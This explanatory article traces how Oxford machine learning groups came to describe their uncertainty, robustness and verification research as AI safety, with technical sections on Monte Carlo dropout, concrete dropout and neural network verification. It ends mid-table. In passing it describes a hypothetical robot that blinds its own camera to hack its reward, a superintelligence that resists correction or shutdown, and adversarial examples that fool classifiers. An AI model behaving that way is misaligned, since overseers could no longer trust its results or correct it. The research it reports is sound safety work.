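# How Oxford uncertainty and robustness researchers came to describe their work as AI safety

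## The Oxford groups and the meaning of "AI safety" in 2016

AI safety is research meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Researchers dispute its scope. Some apply the term to any dangerous failure of an automated system, such as a misread medical scan. Others use it mainly for the danger that machines far more capable than people could escape human control. Between about 2016 and 2026, several machine learning groups at the University of Oxford began to describe some or all of their work as AI safety. They had previously described it as research on uncertainty (how to tell when to distrust a model's prediction), robustness (how well a model copes with unfamiliar or deliberately altered inputs) and formal verification (how to prove that a system behaves as intended).

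### The groups and their departments

Marta Kwiatkowska moved from the University of Birmingham to Oxford's Department of Computer Science in 2007, according to the dates in Academia Europaea's *Marta Z. Kwiatkowska*. Her group, QAVAS (Quantitative Automated Verification And Synthesis), is part of the department's Verification theme. She led the development of PRISM, a program that checks models of systems whose behaviour is partly random, and her group has also worked on verifying pacemaker software.

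Yarin Gal leads the Oxford Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning group, OATML, in the same department. The group studies the theory of machine learning and applies it to fields including medicine, astronomy and autonomous driving. Gal was not yet at Oxford at the start of this history. He submitted his PhD thesis at Cambridge in September 2016 and, according to OATML's *Yarin Gal*, held a research fellowship at a Cambridge college before moving to Oxford. By 2018 he and Kwiatkowska were supervising a doctoral student together.

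Philip Torr formed the Torr Vision Group (TVG) at Oxford Brookes University in 2005 and moved it to the University of Oxford in 2013, where it is part of the Department of Engineering Science. The group originally worked on computer vision, the automated understanding of images. ELLIS Oxford, the local unit of a European network of machine learning researchers, describes a particular emphasis on reconstructing the surrounding world in real time from moving cameras, such as those on drones or "intelligent glasses".

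Maike Osborne, whose publications before 2026 carry the name Michael Osborne, is also in Engineering Science. An older Imperial College London biography describes her as co-leader of the Machine Learning Research Group, part of the department's Robotics Research Group. She works with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a range of plausible values with each prediction. One application, described in the University of Oxford's *Maike Osborne*, is helping self-driving cars detect when roadworks may have made their maps out of date. She reached a much wider public with a 2013 paper, written with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey. Its main finding was that AI and robotics might automate 47% of work.

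The remaining group, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), was based in the Faculty of Philosophy and was not a machine learning laboratory, though its staff included computer scientists, mathematicians and economists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005, initially for three years, and it closed in April 2024. Its staff studied what they called big-picture questions for human civilization, including existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

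### A dog classifier and a cat

*Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Gal, 2016) uses an example to separate the technical subjects. People upload pictures of their dogs to a website, where a classifier trained on photographs of various breeds identifies the breed, and someone uploads a picture of a cat instead.

The usual kind of classifier is a neural network, a model that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numerical parameters. For each breed *d* it computes a raw score *y<sub>d</sub>*, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

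$$p_d = \frac{\exp(y_d)}{\sum_{k}\exp(y_k)}$$

These numbers look like probabilities, and people often mistake them for the model's confidence. Gal's thesis explains the error. The list contains only dog breeds, so the model must assign one of them to the picture of the cat. The exponential function also exaggerates differences. With two breeds, raw scores of 8 and 0 become 0.9997 and 0.0003. The training photographs don't constrain the scores for a cat, so a gap that large can arise by accident, and the website then labels the cat a beagle with near certainty.

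The softmax output does not reflect the fact that many other parameter settings would have fitted the dog photographs about as well. Their predictions would roughly match for a new beagle but might differ wildly for the cat, and a method that takes all the settings into account can report that difference. It reflects **epistemic uncertainty**, which comes from not knowing which parameters or model structure are right. **Aleatoric uncertainty** comes from noise in the data, such as blurred pictures or careless labels. More training examples reduce epistemic uncertainty but do not remove the noise. Better measurement might remove it, which is why Gal avoided the common shorthand of "reducible" and "irreducible" uncertainty. Gal suggested that the model might still return a prediction for the cat, along with the information that the picture lies outside the range of its training data.

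**Robustness** is how well a model keeps working when its inputs change. The cat is an accidental case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. An attacker might instead alter a few pixels in a photograph of a beagle, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it a poodle. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Robustness and uncertainty research overlap here, but the desired output differs. A robust classifier should still label the altered photograph a beagle, while the cat has no correct breed, so the most useful output is a warning.

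**Verification** replaces trials with proof. In QAVAS's *Research Themes*, Kwiatkowska's group describes its central technique, model checking, as one that explores every possible execution of a system model and "unlike testing, amounts to a mathematical proof". Applied to the dog website, the method would begin with one photograph *x* that the classifier *f* labels correctly and a limit ε on how far anyone may alter it. The task is to prove that

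$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon$$

A million test pictures might all miss the one alteration that makes a network classify a beagle as a poodle, whereas a proof covers every picture in a chosen set. Kwiatkowska's *Safety Verification for Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* gives scratches as one example of the changes such a proof should cover. The guarantee holds only inside the chosen set, so a proof about small alterations to a beagle picture doesn't cover a picture of a cat. If the network wrongly classifies the cat as a beagle, one could also give a valid proof that no small alteration changes that answer.

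"Safety" already had a technical meaning in verification research, where it is a kind of property that a system can have. QAVAS gives the example that a car "will never stall while driving autonomously". A safety property can also describe a system with no AI, such as a pacemaker or a network protocol.

### Superintelligence and accidents

By 2016 the phrase "AI safety" had two main meanings, and neither came from verification.

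The older sense of "AI safety" draws on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about how people could keep control of a machine that outperforms them at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the difficulty lies in specifying the machine's goal. If the designers get it slightly wrong, a sufficiently capable system will pursue the wrong thing very effectively. It will also have a reason to resist correction, because being switched off or altered would stop it from achieving its original goal. The possible loss is existential. Research on AI safety in this sense meant work on goals, incentives and control. The institute's list of its work includes a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on how to control an "oracle", an AI confined to answering questions, and a 2016 paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on agents that people can safely interrupt. This research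 had little to do with systems such as a dog classifier, which pursues no goal in the world and which its owner can turn off.

The other meaning arrived in June 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges from machine learning systems because of poor design. They noted that public discussion often called reducing the risk of accidents AI safety. They did not deny the extreme scenarios, but held that one could discuss accidents productively without them and that invoking them invited speculation. Announcing the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

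"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" divided the subject into five research problems according to where in the design process things go wrong, and illustrated each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

| Problem | Source of the failure | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that way is faster |
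| Avoiding reward hacking | The objective has a loophole | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | Must sort rubbish from lost property but can rarely ask the owners |
| Safe exploration | Learning by trial includes trials that do damage | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | Takes habits learned in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

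The last row describes the same problem as the dog website. Amodei and colleagues considered a model that learns from data with one distribution, *p*<sub>0</sub>, and is then used on data with another, *p*\*, for which few or no correct labels are available. They wanted the model to often perform well on *p*\*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The first goal is robustness. Gal described the second in nearly the same words when he discussed what the dog website's model should do with a photo of a cat.

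Statisticians had a standard remedy for milder cases, which was to weight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*<sub>0</sub>(*x*). If greyhounds are twice as common among the uploads as in the training set, each greyhound counts double. This remedy assumes that the right label for any given picture stays the same and only the mix of pictures changes, an assumption known as covariate shift. The estimates become very unstable when the two distributions differ greatly, and the remedy cannot work for the cat because the training set contains no cats to reweight. Amodei and colleagues also objected that nobody can test the assumption without labels from the new setting, so the system may fail silently. They were more interested in methods that estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data, which could show that the breed predictions are now probably wrong without identifying the cat.

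Amodei and colleagues found little earlier work on the two problems that come from a wrong objective, somewhat more on scalable oversight, and a sizable literature on safe exploration and distributional shift. Uncertainty researchers had contributed to both of these last two areas. In the section on safe exploration, Amodei and colleagues cited the 2015 paper by Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani on uncertainty in neural networks, since an agent that can estimate how unsure it is about the value of an action can avoid the riskier ones. But the paper fits distributional shift more closely, because that problem concerns any model that makes predictions, including an ordinary image classifier, and half of its definition requires usable uncertainty.

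*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was less favourable to the other Oxford subjects. It classed attacks on a model as "security", a related topic outside its five problems. Formal verification, according to the paper, had succeeded with aircraft collision avoidance but was "often not feasible" for modern machine learning. The paper cited Osborne's work with Frey as a reference on economic policy, and placed FHI in a "futurist community" that had not focused much on applications to modern systems. So in June 2016 a researcher on uncertainty could call existing work AI safety, in the paper's sense, without changing it, while a verification researcher first had to show that the method worked on neural networks.

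The two meanings overlapped. Amodei and colleagues thanked Toby Ord, one of FHI's authors, for helpful discussions, and they expected practical work on present systems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. Someone worried about hospital scanners and someone worried about superintelligence could therefore both support a project on distribution shift and call it AI safety. Three months later, Gal's thesis used the phrase in another sense, for concerns about automated decisions that could endanger life. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) still treats the list of five problems as a commonly cited taxonomy, but it also tests three of the definitions against real cases and looks for aspects of the harm that a focus on technical design misses.

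### Dating the change

Because the term is so broad, saying that a group "moved into AI safety" can mean any of three things: the researchers adopted a new word, took up a new research problem with new data and methods, or acquired a new employer or funder. Each can happen without the others, so each needs its own date.

The University of Oxford's *Research Projects* lists Kwiatkowska's programme "Mobile Autonomy: Safety, Trust and Integrity", which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, supported from 2015 to 2020. Her funded work therefore had "safety" in its title a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared. But here the word had the meaning verification researchers gave it and applied to robots and self-driving cars, and the grant's title alone doesn't show when her group began to work on neural networks.

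The wider change has four obvious possible causes: closeness to FHI, money from philanthropists concerned about advanced AI, the arrival of large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and government demand for expertise. A cause must come before its effect, so ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022, cannot explain why someone used the term "AI safety" in 2016. Timing is better for ruling out causes than for confirming them, because an earlier event may have had no effect. The timing of each cause also has to be checked separately against the term's first use and its later spread, because government demand that came too late to prompt the first use may still have made AI safety a group's main work.

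FHI's list files the 2012 paper on oracles under "AI Safety", but the list was compiled after the institute closed in 2024, so the heading doesn't show what Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called their work at the time. TVG's home page now lists AI safety as one of the group's two fields, while the department's page on the group, University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning*, still describes its field as the mathematical theory of computer vision and artificial intelligence. Neither description is dated. Papers, theses and grant records usually are, so they are safer evidence for chronology. Even when web pages and biographies are dated, they don't establish motives, because a professor who came to fear for humanity's future may describe the work in the same words as one who was seeking funding.

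## 2015 to 2017: Bayesian deep learning takes up the term

Bayesian deep learning combines neural networks with Bayesian probability theory, in which a researcher assigns probabilities to possible explanations and revises those probabilities as data arrive. Gal, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, and his supervisor Zoubin Ghahramani introduced one of the field's most popular methods in June 2015, a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described it as a way to measure uncertainty. Within about two years, while still at Cambridge, Gal was also describing it as a contribution to AI safety.

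### Monte Carlo dropout

An ordinary training run ends with one setting of the network's parameters, written ω. A Bayesian neural network keeps many. The researcher chooses a prior distribution *p*(ω), which describes plausible settings before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior *p*(ω | *D*), which gives more weight to the settings that fit the training data *D*. The prediction for a new input *x* is an average over all of them:

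$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega$$

For the cat on the dog website, this average would be spread over several breeds.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Researchers had worked on approximations since the early 1990s, but several recent ones doubled the number of parameters and took longer to train. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed an approximation that needed less computation and was based on dropout, a technique many practitioners already used to reduce overfitting. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's units to zero for each training example, so the network can't depend on any particular combination of units and is less likely to memorise chance patterns in the training data. Practitioners normally switched dropout off after training.

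The link to Bayesian theory runs through variational inference. This technique replaces the intractable posterior with a simpler distribution *q*(ω) and adjusts *q* until it lies as close to the posterior as its form allows. Gal and Ghahramani chose a *q* that multiplies the columns of each weight matrix by random zeros and ones:

$$W_i=M_i\,\mathrm{diag}(z_i),\qquad z_{i,j}\sim\mathrm{Bernoulli}(1-p_i)$$

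Here *M<sub>i</sub>* holds the adjustable weights of layer *i*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of dropping a unit. Bringing *q* close to the posterior means minimising

$$-\int q(\omega)\log p(Y\mid X,\omega)\,d\omega+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

where *X* and *Y* are the training inputs and their labels. The integral is small when the sampled networks fit the data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far *q* has moved from the prior. If one estimates the integral with a single random draw of zeros and ones per training example, it becomes the usual training loss of a network with dropout. The KL term becomes weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Anyone who had trained a network with dropout and weight decay had therefore already performed approximate Bayesian inference, whether or not they knew it. Strictly, the posterior belongs to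 a deep Gaussian process, a layered relative of the method that Osborne used.

Getting the uncertainty out requires only that dropout stay on after training. The user passes the same input through the network *T* times, with a fresh random selection of dropped units each time, and collects the outputs *ŷ*<sub>1</sub> to *ŷ<sub>T</sub>*. For a single numerical output,

$$\mathbb{E}[y]\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[y]\approx\tau^{-1}+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^{\,2}-\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t\Big)^2$$

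The term τ<sup>−1</sup> is the model's assumed variance for noise in the data, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The rest of the predictive variance is the variance across passes, which represents epistemic uncertainty. If five passes return 4, 5, 6, 6 and 9, the mean is 6 and the variance across passes is 2.8. With a noise variance of 1, the predictive variance is 3.8. Gal and Ghahramani called the procedure MC dropout, where MC stands for Monte Carlo, the general name for estimation by random sampling.

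They tried it on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, Hawaii, and tested how networks extrapolated well beyond the data. With dropout off, a five-layer network predicted a plainly wrong value with high confidence. With dropout on, the same network's average prediction was no better, but its predictions varied widely across repeated passes. This spread also depended on the type of unit in the network, a design choice unrelated to safety. It kept growing with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units, but levelled off in those with TanH units.

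In a second test, Gal and Ghahramani trained a network on handwritten digits and showed it a "1" that rotated over twelve images. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. On images it labelled 5, a single pass could give that answer a very high softmax score, but across 100 passes the scores scattered over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They wrote that one would expect the model to ask a person for a label for such images. They also compared dropout with two specialised Bayesian methods on ten standard prediction datasets. Dropout matched or beat both on all but the yacht hydrodynamics dataset, where one of the other methods had a lower error.

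### Entropy and mutual information

The variance formula suits numerical outputs. A classifier returns a list of probabilities on each pass, and Gal's thesis surveyed ways of reducing many such lists to one number. Write *p<sub>t,c</sub>* for the probability that pass *t* gives to class *c*, and *p̄<sub>c</sub>* for the average over passes. **Predictive entropy** measures how evenly the averaged prediction is spread over the classes:

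$$H=-\sum_c \bar p_c\log_2\bar p_c,\qquad \bar p_c=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_{t,c}$$

It is zero when the average puts everything on one class and greatest when all classes are equally likely. **Mutual information** takes this total and subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes:

$$I=H-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(-\sum_c p_{t,c}\log_2 p_{t,c}\Big)$$

What remains is the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between passes. In Gal's example a network has to decide whether a picture shows a dog or a cat:

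| Probability of "dog" on each pass | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of one pass | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.5 every time | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 on half the passes, 0 on the other half | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

In both of the uncertain cases the average is 0.5 for each animal, so the predictive entropy is −0.5 log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 − 0.5 log<sub>2</sub> 0.5 = 1 bit. When every pass returns 0.5, all the sampled networks agree that the picture is ambiguous, which is aleatoric uncertainty. When half the passes return 1 and half return 0, each sampled network is certain and they contradict one another, which is epistemic uncertainty. (The thesis prints 0.5 for all the non-zero values. That is right for a third measure, the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the most common answer, but the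 entropy formulas give 1 bit.)

The same number is also used in active learning, which has little to do with danger. In this technique, a network chooses which examples a person should label next. In the lecture slides *Bayesian Deep Learning*, Gal (2017) reported an experiment on handwritten digits in which choosing images by mutual information brought the error down to 5% after 335 labels, compared with 835 for images chosen at random. The thesis placed active learning among the applications "beside AI safety".

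### "AI safety" in a Cambridge thesis

In Section 1.3 of the thesis introduction, "Model uncertainty and AI safety", Gal observed that machine learning systems were moving from toy data into settings where people hand control to them and a mistake could threaten life. He listed automated decisions and recommendations in medicine, the control of drones and self-driving cars, high-frequency trading and the control of critical systems, and put them all "under the umbrella field of AI safety".

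Gal acknowledged that this was an unusual reading. He wrote that other interpretations mostly concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. His example was work on preventing reward hacking, citing Amodei and colleagues. He was concerned instead with supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples and the danger is that it maps an input to the wrong output. He drew the contrast more sharply than he needed to, because distributional shift, one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues had listed, already covered supervised models.

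In each of Gal's cases, a wrong output can lead to harm in a different way. In the medical case, an automated system suggests a diagnosis to the expert reading a scan. If the scan is unlike anything in the training data, the suggestion may be unreasonable and still sway the expert. With an uncertainty estimate, the expert would know when the system is "essentially guessing at random".

In a self-driving car, a component that labels parts of the camera image may pass its labels to fixed driving rules, which can't correct a wrong label. Gal's example was the first death involving an assisted driving system. A component had failed to distinguish the white side of a turning trailer from a bright sky. If the component could report uncertainty about whether the image showed sky or a vehicle, the system could prompt the driver to take over.

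The trading case is about economic damage, so it only loosely fits a definition based on danger to life. Gal worried that an unusual command from an automated trader could destabilise a market. He noted that developers could formally verify systems built from explicit rules before deployment, but not systems based on machine learning. He proposed treating uncertain outputs as special cases, either by passing the input to a person or by running a slower and more elaborate model on it.

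The thesis therefore recommended much the same thing in every setting: estimate the uncertainty, and hand the decision to someone or something else when it is high. The section does not discuss machines that resist correction or outwit their designers. Some of its examples came from the 2015 paper, which had suggested that a post office sorting letters, or a nuclear power plant with an automated system for critical infrastructure, might refer uncertain inputs to a person. Gal and Ghahramani presented these as reasons to measure uncertainty. The thesis placed them under the heading of AI safety, a term Gal had newly adopted for a research problem he was already working on.

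The change dates from some time between September 2016 and the middle of 2017. The thesis's title page is dated September 2016, and Gal's blog post *Uncertainty in Deep Learning (PhD Thesis)* (2016), dated 13 October, lists "a discussion of AI safety and model uncertainty" among the new parts. But he updated the post in June 2017, and the online copy of the chapter cites a US crash report from January 2017, so he revised at least some of the text after submitting it.

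The 2017 slides list Gal's posts as research fellowships at Cambridge and at the Alan Turing Institute in London. He had no group at Oxford yet, so working in the same university as FHI cannot explain why he first used the term. FHI could still have influenced him from a distance, as could anything else he read. Google and Qualcomm fellowships funded his doctorate. Section 1.3 cites only one work on AI safety, the paper by Amodei and colleagues.

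Gal also used the term "AI safety" loosely. In the slides, he applied it to the complaint that deep learning models are "easily fooled", and suggested that uncertainty might reveal an attack with adversarial examples, which were not among the five problems Amodei and colleagues described.

### Uncertainty in a driving pipeline

A self-driving car runs several models in sequence, and an error in one is passed to the next. *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) proposed applying Bayesian deep learning to the whole sequence. All seven authors were in Cambridge's engineering department, and two, Gal and Adrian Weller, also belonged to the Turing Institute. The title echoes *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues, which the paper cited on the difficulty of choosing a performance measure without unintended consequences.

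McAllister and colleagues divided the car's software into three layers. Perception identifies the road, the other vehicles and the car's own position. Prediction estimates where everything else will move, and decision sets the car's route and motion. Conventional systems pass a single best answer from one layer to the next. McAllister and colleagues wanted every layer to accept probability distributions as inputs and produce them as outputs.

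Their example is a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across the path of the automated one. Perception detects the car but misses its flashing indicator and the fact that it is in the turning lane. Some invented numbers show why the form of the output matters. Suppose the perception layer assigns a probability of 0.3 to a flashing indicator, and suppose that cars with a flashing indicator turn 90% of the time and other cars 5% of the time. If perception passes on only its best answer, "no indicator", the prediction layer calculates a 5% chance of a turn. If it passes on the probability, the result is

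$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.05=0.305$$

A car programmed to slow down whenever the chance of an obstruction exceeds 10% would carry on in one case and brake in the other, even though the perception error was the same in both.

This argument depends on probabilities that can be combined. McAllister and colleagues accepted that uncertainty could be estimated in other ways, such as by training several networks and comparing them, but objected that the resulting uncertainties might not combine meaningfully across a pipeline. They also wanted to judge each component by its effect on the whole journey. Computer vision researchers usually score a segmentation system by the share of pixels it labels correctly, but for a car, detecting an object matters more than tracing its outline precisely. Scoring the car on collisions alone would not work either, because a car that never moved would get a perfect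 score.

The paper is a research agenda, and its evidence covers only the perception layer. In one image, a system that estimates distance made an error on the reflective window of a parked car and gave high uncertainty there. The authors knew of no work on predicting traffic from uncertain inputs. A system could pass samples from perception to prediction, much as in Monte Carlo dropout, but this was of limited use in real time. The authors also warned that existing approximations could underestimate uncertainty, and that errors from several approximations might build up along the pipeline.

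In the paper, "safety" meant performing reliably "to a safe standard across all reasonable contexts". Because passengers would also have to feel safe, the paper discussed two other aims alongside it, interpretability and compliance with the law and with passengers' wishes. This use of "safety" was close to the ordinary meaning of road safety and far from the control of superintelligent machines.

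### Whether the uncertainty shrinks with more data

The medical and driving proposals both assume that the spread between dropout passes measures epistemic uncertainty. Ian Osband, a reinforcement learning researcher, disputed this in 2016. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, and he objected that dropout's variance need not. For example, someone who begins with no opinion about a coin and sees 10 heads and 10 tails should estimate the chance of heads at 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. After 1,000 of each, the estimate is the same, but the standard deviation is about 0.01.

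The smallest possible network shows the difficulty. It has a single weight *m*, which dropout sets to zero with probability *p*, and it learns from noiseless data in which *y* = *wx*. Training on squared error settles at *m* = *w*. Each later pass then returns *wx* with probability 1 − *p* and zero otherwise, so the standard deviation across passes is

$$|wx|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

This formula does not include the number of training examples. With *p* = 0.1, the standard deviation is 30% of the correct answer whether there are ten examples or ten million, even though one example is enough to determine *w*.

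Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) stated the objection as a general lemma in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Copying every item in a dataset leaves the average loss unchanged, so training with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights has the same solution, and predictions have the same spread across dropout passes. A system that relies on this spread can't distinguish data observed once from the same data observed a thousand times. They conceded that the lemma was "somewhat contrived", since real datasets do not grow by duplication, but it isolates the fault that the dropout rate does not depend on the data.

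Gal, Hron and Kendall had replied in May 2017 with *Concrete Dropout*. They thanked Osband for discussions that led to the work and largely accepted the point about a fixed rate. A network with a fixed rate could reduce the spread only by shrinking its weights, and it would then fit the data badly. They answered that good uncertainty estimates had always required the user to adapt the rate to the data. Until then, this had meant training the network repeatedly with different rates and keeping the best one. That took a lot of computation for a large vision model, and it was impossible for an agent that collects new data continually, because the process would have to start again after every episode.

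Concrete dropout learns the rate together with the weights. For *N* training examples, of which the computer processes a random batch *S* of size *M* at a time, it minimises

$$-\frac1M\sum_{i\in S}\log p\big(y_i\mid f^{\omega}(x_i)\big)+\frac1N\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The KL term includes the negative of the entropy of the dropout switch, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*), multiplied by the width of the layer. That entropy is greatest at *p* = 0.5, so the term pushes the dropout rate up towards one half. Because the whole KL term is divided by *N*, this effect weakens as data accumulate, and fitting the data drives the rate down. Training follows gradients, and a switch that is either on or off has no useful gradient, so Gal and colleagues replaced it with a random number between 0 and 1 that usually falls close to one end. The method is named after the Concrete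 distribution, which this number follows.

They tested it on artificial data from a straight line, *y* = 2*x* + 8, with added noise of standard deviation 1. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimate of the noise approached the true value of 1. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 and ended between 0.2 and 0.4. In a task of balancing a pendulum on a cart, the agent's uncertainty about the physics fell from one episode to the next, while its reward matched that of an earlier system with a fixed dropout rate. On a benchmark of street scenes, the accuracy score rose only slightly, from 67.2 to 67.4. The main practical benefit was that nobody had to tune the dropout rates by hand.

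This answered the objection in its simplest form, though the rates were still far from zero after 10,000 examples from a straight line. Osband and colleagues accepted that learning the rate improved the approximation, but pointed out that nothing guaranteed how fast the uncertainty would converge or how close it would come to exact Bayesian inference. They preferred an ensemble of separately trained networks, and to each one they added a second network with fixed random weights. The members learn to agree where there are data, and the random networks keep their predictions different elsewhere.

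How much the dispute matters depends on the use. A hospital's classifier has a fixed training set, and its users mainly need to know which scans are unusual. The thesis had already acknowledged that dropout's uncertainty was not calibrated, meaning that its size might not match the actual frequency of errors, and suggested comparing each case with a set of known ones. A standard deviation of 5 is alarming if almost all the known cases fall between 0.2 and 2, but unremarkable if most fall between 10 and 15. An error in the overall scale does little harm to this comparison. The objection is more serious for an agent that keeps learning, and for the driving pipeline of McAllister and colleagues, where the decision layer needs an actual probability of collision rather than a ranking.

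### Bayesian methods since then

No single method has become standard, and a decade after the dropout paper researchers were still checking the basic behaviour of such methods on small, controlled problems. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) wrote that quantifying uncertainty had become "exceedingly difficult" with complex models such as deep networks, and that researchers had proposed a "plethora" of techniques. They compared six of these techniques as forms of approximate Bayesian inference, using artificial datasets built for the purpose.

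Another drawback of repeated sampling is that ten passes take ten times the computation of one. Parallel hardware can reduce the delay, but the same computation could be used to run a larger model. Joost van Amersfoort, a doctoral student in Gal's Oxford group from 2018 to 2023 according to OATML's *Joost van Amersfoort*, worked on estimating uncertainty from a single pass. Oxford researchers later returned to repeated sampling for language models with semantic entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the meanings of a model's sampled answers.

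## 2016 to 2021: safety as a property to be tested or proved

By October 2016, a month after Gal submitted the Cambridge thesis, Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford was applying verification to neural networks. The group treated safety as a property that one could prove or refute for a single decision by a network. Some researchers in Torr's group also wrote verification algorithms, while others attacked vision networks that were too large for any such algorithm.

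### A label that must not change

Unlike a pacemaker, an image classifier has no written specification, only the expectation that it should agree with a person. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines safety using a set of images around an image *x*. The user chooses images similar enough that a person would give them all the same label as *x*. The network's decision about *x* is safe if the network does the same. A network can therefore be safe for one photograph of a beagle and unsafe for another.

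Each pixel in a digital image has a finite number of possible values, so a computer could in principle check every image in the region, but in practice there are far too many. If each pixel of a 28 by 28 picture may stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3<sup>784</sup> versions, or about 10<sup>374</sup>. Huang and colleagues organised the search around "manipulations", small steps that represent changes such as a scratch or a different camera angle. Starting from the original image, the program follows every possible sequence of manipulations until each one leaves the region. If the steps are small enough that the label cannot change undetected between neighbouring points, a search that finds no change proves that every image in the region gets the same label.

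It is hard to tell whether the steps are that fine, so the method also works through the network layer by layer. It maps the region and the steps to values in the next layer, and requires finer steps there that can reproduce each earlier one. Huang and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a small network that classifies points as above or below a curve. They took the point (3.59, 1.11) and a square extending one unit from it in each direction. At the input layer, the program tried the centre and eight points around it, and all nine had the same label, although the square contained points with the other label. At the first hidden layer, the steps were finer, and the search found one of those points.

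The computation required grows exponentially with the number of values that the search may alter. For image classifiers, Huang and colleagues therefore let their program, DLV, alter only the values in one early layer that were furthest from the layer's average.

| Images | Network's parameters | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,810 | For most images, changing at most 100 values in the first hidden layer changed the label |
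| Small colour pictures in ten classes | 1,250,858 | The program took from a few seconds to 20 minutes to find an adversarial example |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes | 138,357,544 | One street sign became a "bird house" after 6,346 changes; for another, the program found no failure with 20,000 |

On a separate set of German traffic signs, the program took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79.

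The paper claimed that the method would find an adversarial example whenever one existed in the region. That is true in theory, but the experiments gave a weaker guarantee. In the largest network, the search covered 20,000 of the 3,211,264 values in the layer under study, or 0.6%, so the street sign that passed might still fail if the other values changed. The experiments also used an approximate version of the rule for refining steps. A year later, another group of Oxford researchers, including Torr, left the method out of a comparison because, they said, approaches limited to certain perturbations gave no formal guarantee.

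### The smallest output a network can produce

That comparison was *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* by Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017). Four of its five authors were at Oxford and the fifth, Pushmeet Kohli, was at DeepMind. They turned verification into a search for a minimum. For the beagle photograph, this would be the smallest margin, over all permitted alterations, between the network's score for "beagle" and its highest score for any other breed. If that minimum is positive, no permitted alteration changes the label. If it is negative, the altered picture that produces it is an adversarial example.

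Finding the minimum is hard because of units such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Knowing which ReLUs are "on", meaning they receive positive numbers, makes the rest of the calculation linear and easy. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations of "on" and "off", and no known algorithm handles every case efficiently.

Bunel and colleagues used **branch and bound**, a standard technique in optimisation. The program quickly computes a lower bound on the output over the whole region. If the bound is high enough, the property holds. Otherwise the program splits the region, bounds each piece and discards the pieces that pass. It also tries sample points, since a single point that violates the property disproves it.

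The paper's appendix has a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs:

$$a=\max(x_1+x_2,\,0),\qquad b=\max(-x_1-x_2,\,0),\qquad y=-a-b$$

The task is to prove that *y* is always greater than −5. The simplest lower bound comes from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with the range it might lie in. Both *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and its negative lie between −4 and 4, so *a* and *b* each lie between 0 and 4, and *y* can't be lower than −8. That isn't enough. Splitting the range of *x*<sub>1</sub> at zero raises the bound to −6, and splitting *x*<sub>2</sub> as well raises it to −4:

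| Part of the input region | Range of *a* | Range of *b* | Lower bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −8 |
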